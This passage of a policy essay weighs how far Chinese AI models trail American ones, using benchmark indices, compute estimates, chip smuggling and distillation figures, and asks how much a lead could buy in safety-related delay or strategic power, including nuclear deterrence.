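Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then overstates its ability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it is based on private questions or answers. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones then grew from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may come from the harder coding and science tasks that the company also added.

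By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth with 47, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi Ruifeng, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old index. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version is reasonable because it tests whether a model can work for a long time on hard problems.

A percentage gap between American and Chinese models can understate or overstate the American lead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. If the best models all score near the top of a test, a large difference in ability can look small. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their work,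 described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test in which models had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet that same month Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind on such tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. When the best models improve this quickly, a few months can double a score.

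"Months behind" can also mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. The difference between the two grows when progress speeds up. According to Qi, the research organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, probably mainly because the company uses AI in its research. If an American laboratory starts six months ahead and works at 1.9 times the old speed for a year, while a Chinese one stays at the old speed, the Chinese laboratory will end the year about nine months behind in the first sense and about 17 in the second. Chinese laboratories use AI in their research too, so the real difference is presumably smaller. Qi says there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed.

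Public tests also miss models that companies keep private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and says Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the published gap. But a lead of three to nine months is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

### The much larger lead in computing power

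Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

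These figures measure different things. The 4 percent covers one year's output from two companies. It leaves out the American chips that China has bought, stockpiled or smuggled, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The 7 percent compares two sites. Segal's figures for May 2025 give a ratio of about five to one for computing clusters already running. That ratio should grow if American companies keep adding chips so much faster.

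American laboratories have far more compute than Chinese ones, but their models are so far only a few months ahead. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but that laboratories with less compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently. Repeating a discovery also usually costs less than making it, and Chinese laboratories use some chips and knowledge from the United States.

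### How a lead leaks

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide China's AI capabilities into those it produces at home and those it gets from America. Home-grown capability comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The rest comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from American companies, training environments bought from suppliers, and the use of American models in Chinese research.

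Chips can be smuggled into China on a very large scale. Anthropic says American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Chinese companies can legally rent such chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and the American government has approved sales of H200 chips to China. Chinese researchers can use all these chips for their own work, and they would keep what they learn even if the supply stopped.

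Distillation transfers a model's abilities more directly, and Qi explains that it has become more valuable because of how AI agents are trained. For training an agent to repair software, the finished code is less useful than a record of how a strong model read the program, found the fault, ran tests and changed its approach when they failed. A developer with enough of these records can train a capable model with limited compute. SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that companies barred from Claude can reach it through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from.

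If an American company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, a Chinese laboratory can download them the same day. This shortens the lead only if the model is better than what China already has. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, so Moonshot could probably learn little from it. Chinese open-weight models do more to reduce America's lead over other countries. The entente strategy's offer to those countries is worth less if they can download a model three months behind the frontier and run it on their own chips.

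Espionage could remove a lead in models at once, because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, even one its maker has never released. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying could make any advantage short-lived. But a lead in compute would survive the theft, so China could run far fewer copies of the stolen model.

### How much distillation explains

The American advisory of September 2026 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, and China's commerce ministry rejected the charge. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

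The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic, which attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. SCSP breaks them down:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Chinese developers evidently think distillation is worth a lot of effort, but the exchange counts do not measure how much it helped them. Companies with more exchanges did not always have better models. Alibaba had more than Moonshot, but Moonshot's model ranks higher. DeepSeek had by far the fewest, yet its R1 model brought China within about 3 points of the American frontier on Epoch AI's index in January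 2025. By that November the gap had grown to about 9 points. This comparison is rough, because the counts cover different periods and only one American company's models. SCSP itself warns that test scores cannot separate the effect of Chinese engineering from that of copying.

*America First* concludes that Kimi K3 borrowed from American models, but that this does not explain all of its abilities. It adds that Chinese laboratories pioneered techniques that American ones now use. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

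American companies have begun to block distillation more aggressively, which should provide better evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind while China's supply of chips stays about the same, the American official was probably right.

### From a better model to power

A better model does not by itself give a country power over anyone. For a country to win a war with AI-driven drones, for example, its AI first has to produce a better design or better control software. Factories then have to build the drones in large numbers, and the armed forces have to learn to use them against an enemy who adapts. Finally, the rival's leaders have to decide that they would lose and that accepting terms is better than fighting.

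Each step takes time. If a country needs two years to build and field the drones, a nine-month lead in models may disappear before the drones are ready. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make a similar point about economic growth, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A superintelligence might speed up these steps, but it would still need factories, and China has a great many.

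Hacking needs much less time and equipment. Anthropic expects governments to be able to field some new AI capabilities within weeks. It reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. An attacker who had such a model first could presumably have found and exploited many of the same flaws. A short lead is therefore most useful in hacking, though it becomes less useful as defenders fix their software and rivals get similar models.

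Bauschard suggests asking whether an advantage works outside a test, defeats the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release. The ability to disable a rival's weapons through attacks it could not detect would probably qualify, unlike a higher place in a ranking.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Imposing terms on China would also mean dealing with its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. In *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution* (RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that such approaches could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

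A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 98 percent of them, leaving ten. If the attacker's missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through, and one could destroy a city. The attacker would have to do far better at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could meanwhile add decoys and launchers, as Soviet scientists recommended in response to SDI.

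One reply is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. That is true, but a government would be risking its cities on an invention never tested against a real enemy. A stronger reply, from Rendall and colleagues, is that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. China's leaders, for example, might doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike even if they would.

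Supporters of a lead can also argue that democracies would not need to defeat China's nuclear forces, because no government would start a nuclear war over lost export markets or a break-in to its computer networks. A large lead could bring a great deal of influence through trade and hacking, although probably not enough to make China give up building advanced AI.

If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect China from an American superintelligence, they should also protect America from a Chinese one. America would then have less reason to fear coming second, which Amodei worries would let China dominate democracies militarily. Allies without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, would be less safe because they rely on an American promise to defend them. Taiwan would also be less safe, since it lacks even a formal promise.

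### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Autumn 2026 was an early test of whether American companies would use a lead to slow down. They were ahead, and several of their leaders said AI was moving too fast. Axios reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development.

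The companies kept releasing stronger models. On Artificial Analysis's new index, the top score rose from 58 in late October to 65 in early December, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved on their October scores. There was no sign yet that they were using their lead to slow down. They had probably begun work on these models before September, though, so a few weeks is too short to judge them harshly.

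The December scores help explain why. OpenAI and Google were each 3 points behind Anthropic, while the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. An American company that paused would lose its place to another American company long before Moonshot caught up. America's lead over China therefore does little for a company that wants to slow down alone.

The government could hold every company to the same pace, but Trump has shown no interest in this, and Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Axios reported that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The White House did persuade six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external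 auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Auditors might make it easier to check whether companies are complying with a later slowdown, but hiring them does not itself slow development.

The companies also disagree about what to limit. In late November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

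Some safety work would hardly reduce the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much total computing power as China. If a law made companies use 5 percent of their compute for testing and safety research, the ratio would fall only to 9.5 to one. Safety measures that require waiting would instead use up America's lead in time, which is much smaller.

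### How much delay a 12-month lead would buy

Suppose Chinese laboratories would need 12 months to match American companies' models by themselves, but only 6 with distillation and other leaks. If all the American companies then pause development to work on safety, China catches up after 6 months. If they slowed to half speed instead, they would spread the same 6 months of delay over a year.

A careful government would keep part of the lead in reserve in case it had underestimated China. If it kept 2 months, 4 would be left. But if the American companies had no agreement and the second was a month behind, the leading company could wait only a month before losing its place.

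| Situation | Longest delay for safety |
|---|---|
| China copies nothing | 12 months |
| China copies in 6 months | 6 months |
| China copies in 6 months, and America keeps 2 in reserve | 4 months |
| The American companies have no agreement | 1 month |

A delay of 4 months would roughly cover the waiting period that Amodei proposes, but not the extra year or two he wants. The example is also optimistic, because the measured lead in late 2026 was three to nine months. A rival that feared losing might shorten the delay further by sabotaging American projects.

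However, a pause would also slow a rival that depends on copying. Once Chinese laboratories had caught up with the paused American models, they could advance only as fast as their own chips and researchers allowed. If that were slow, America could pause for more than 6 months without falling far behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore think the most important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

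If China has caught up mainly by copying American models through distillation, as some American officials say, that is a reason to think a pause would be fairly safe. If Chinese talent explains more of the progress, blocking distillation will do less to widen the lead, and a pause will use up the lead faster.
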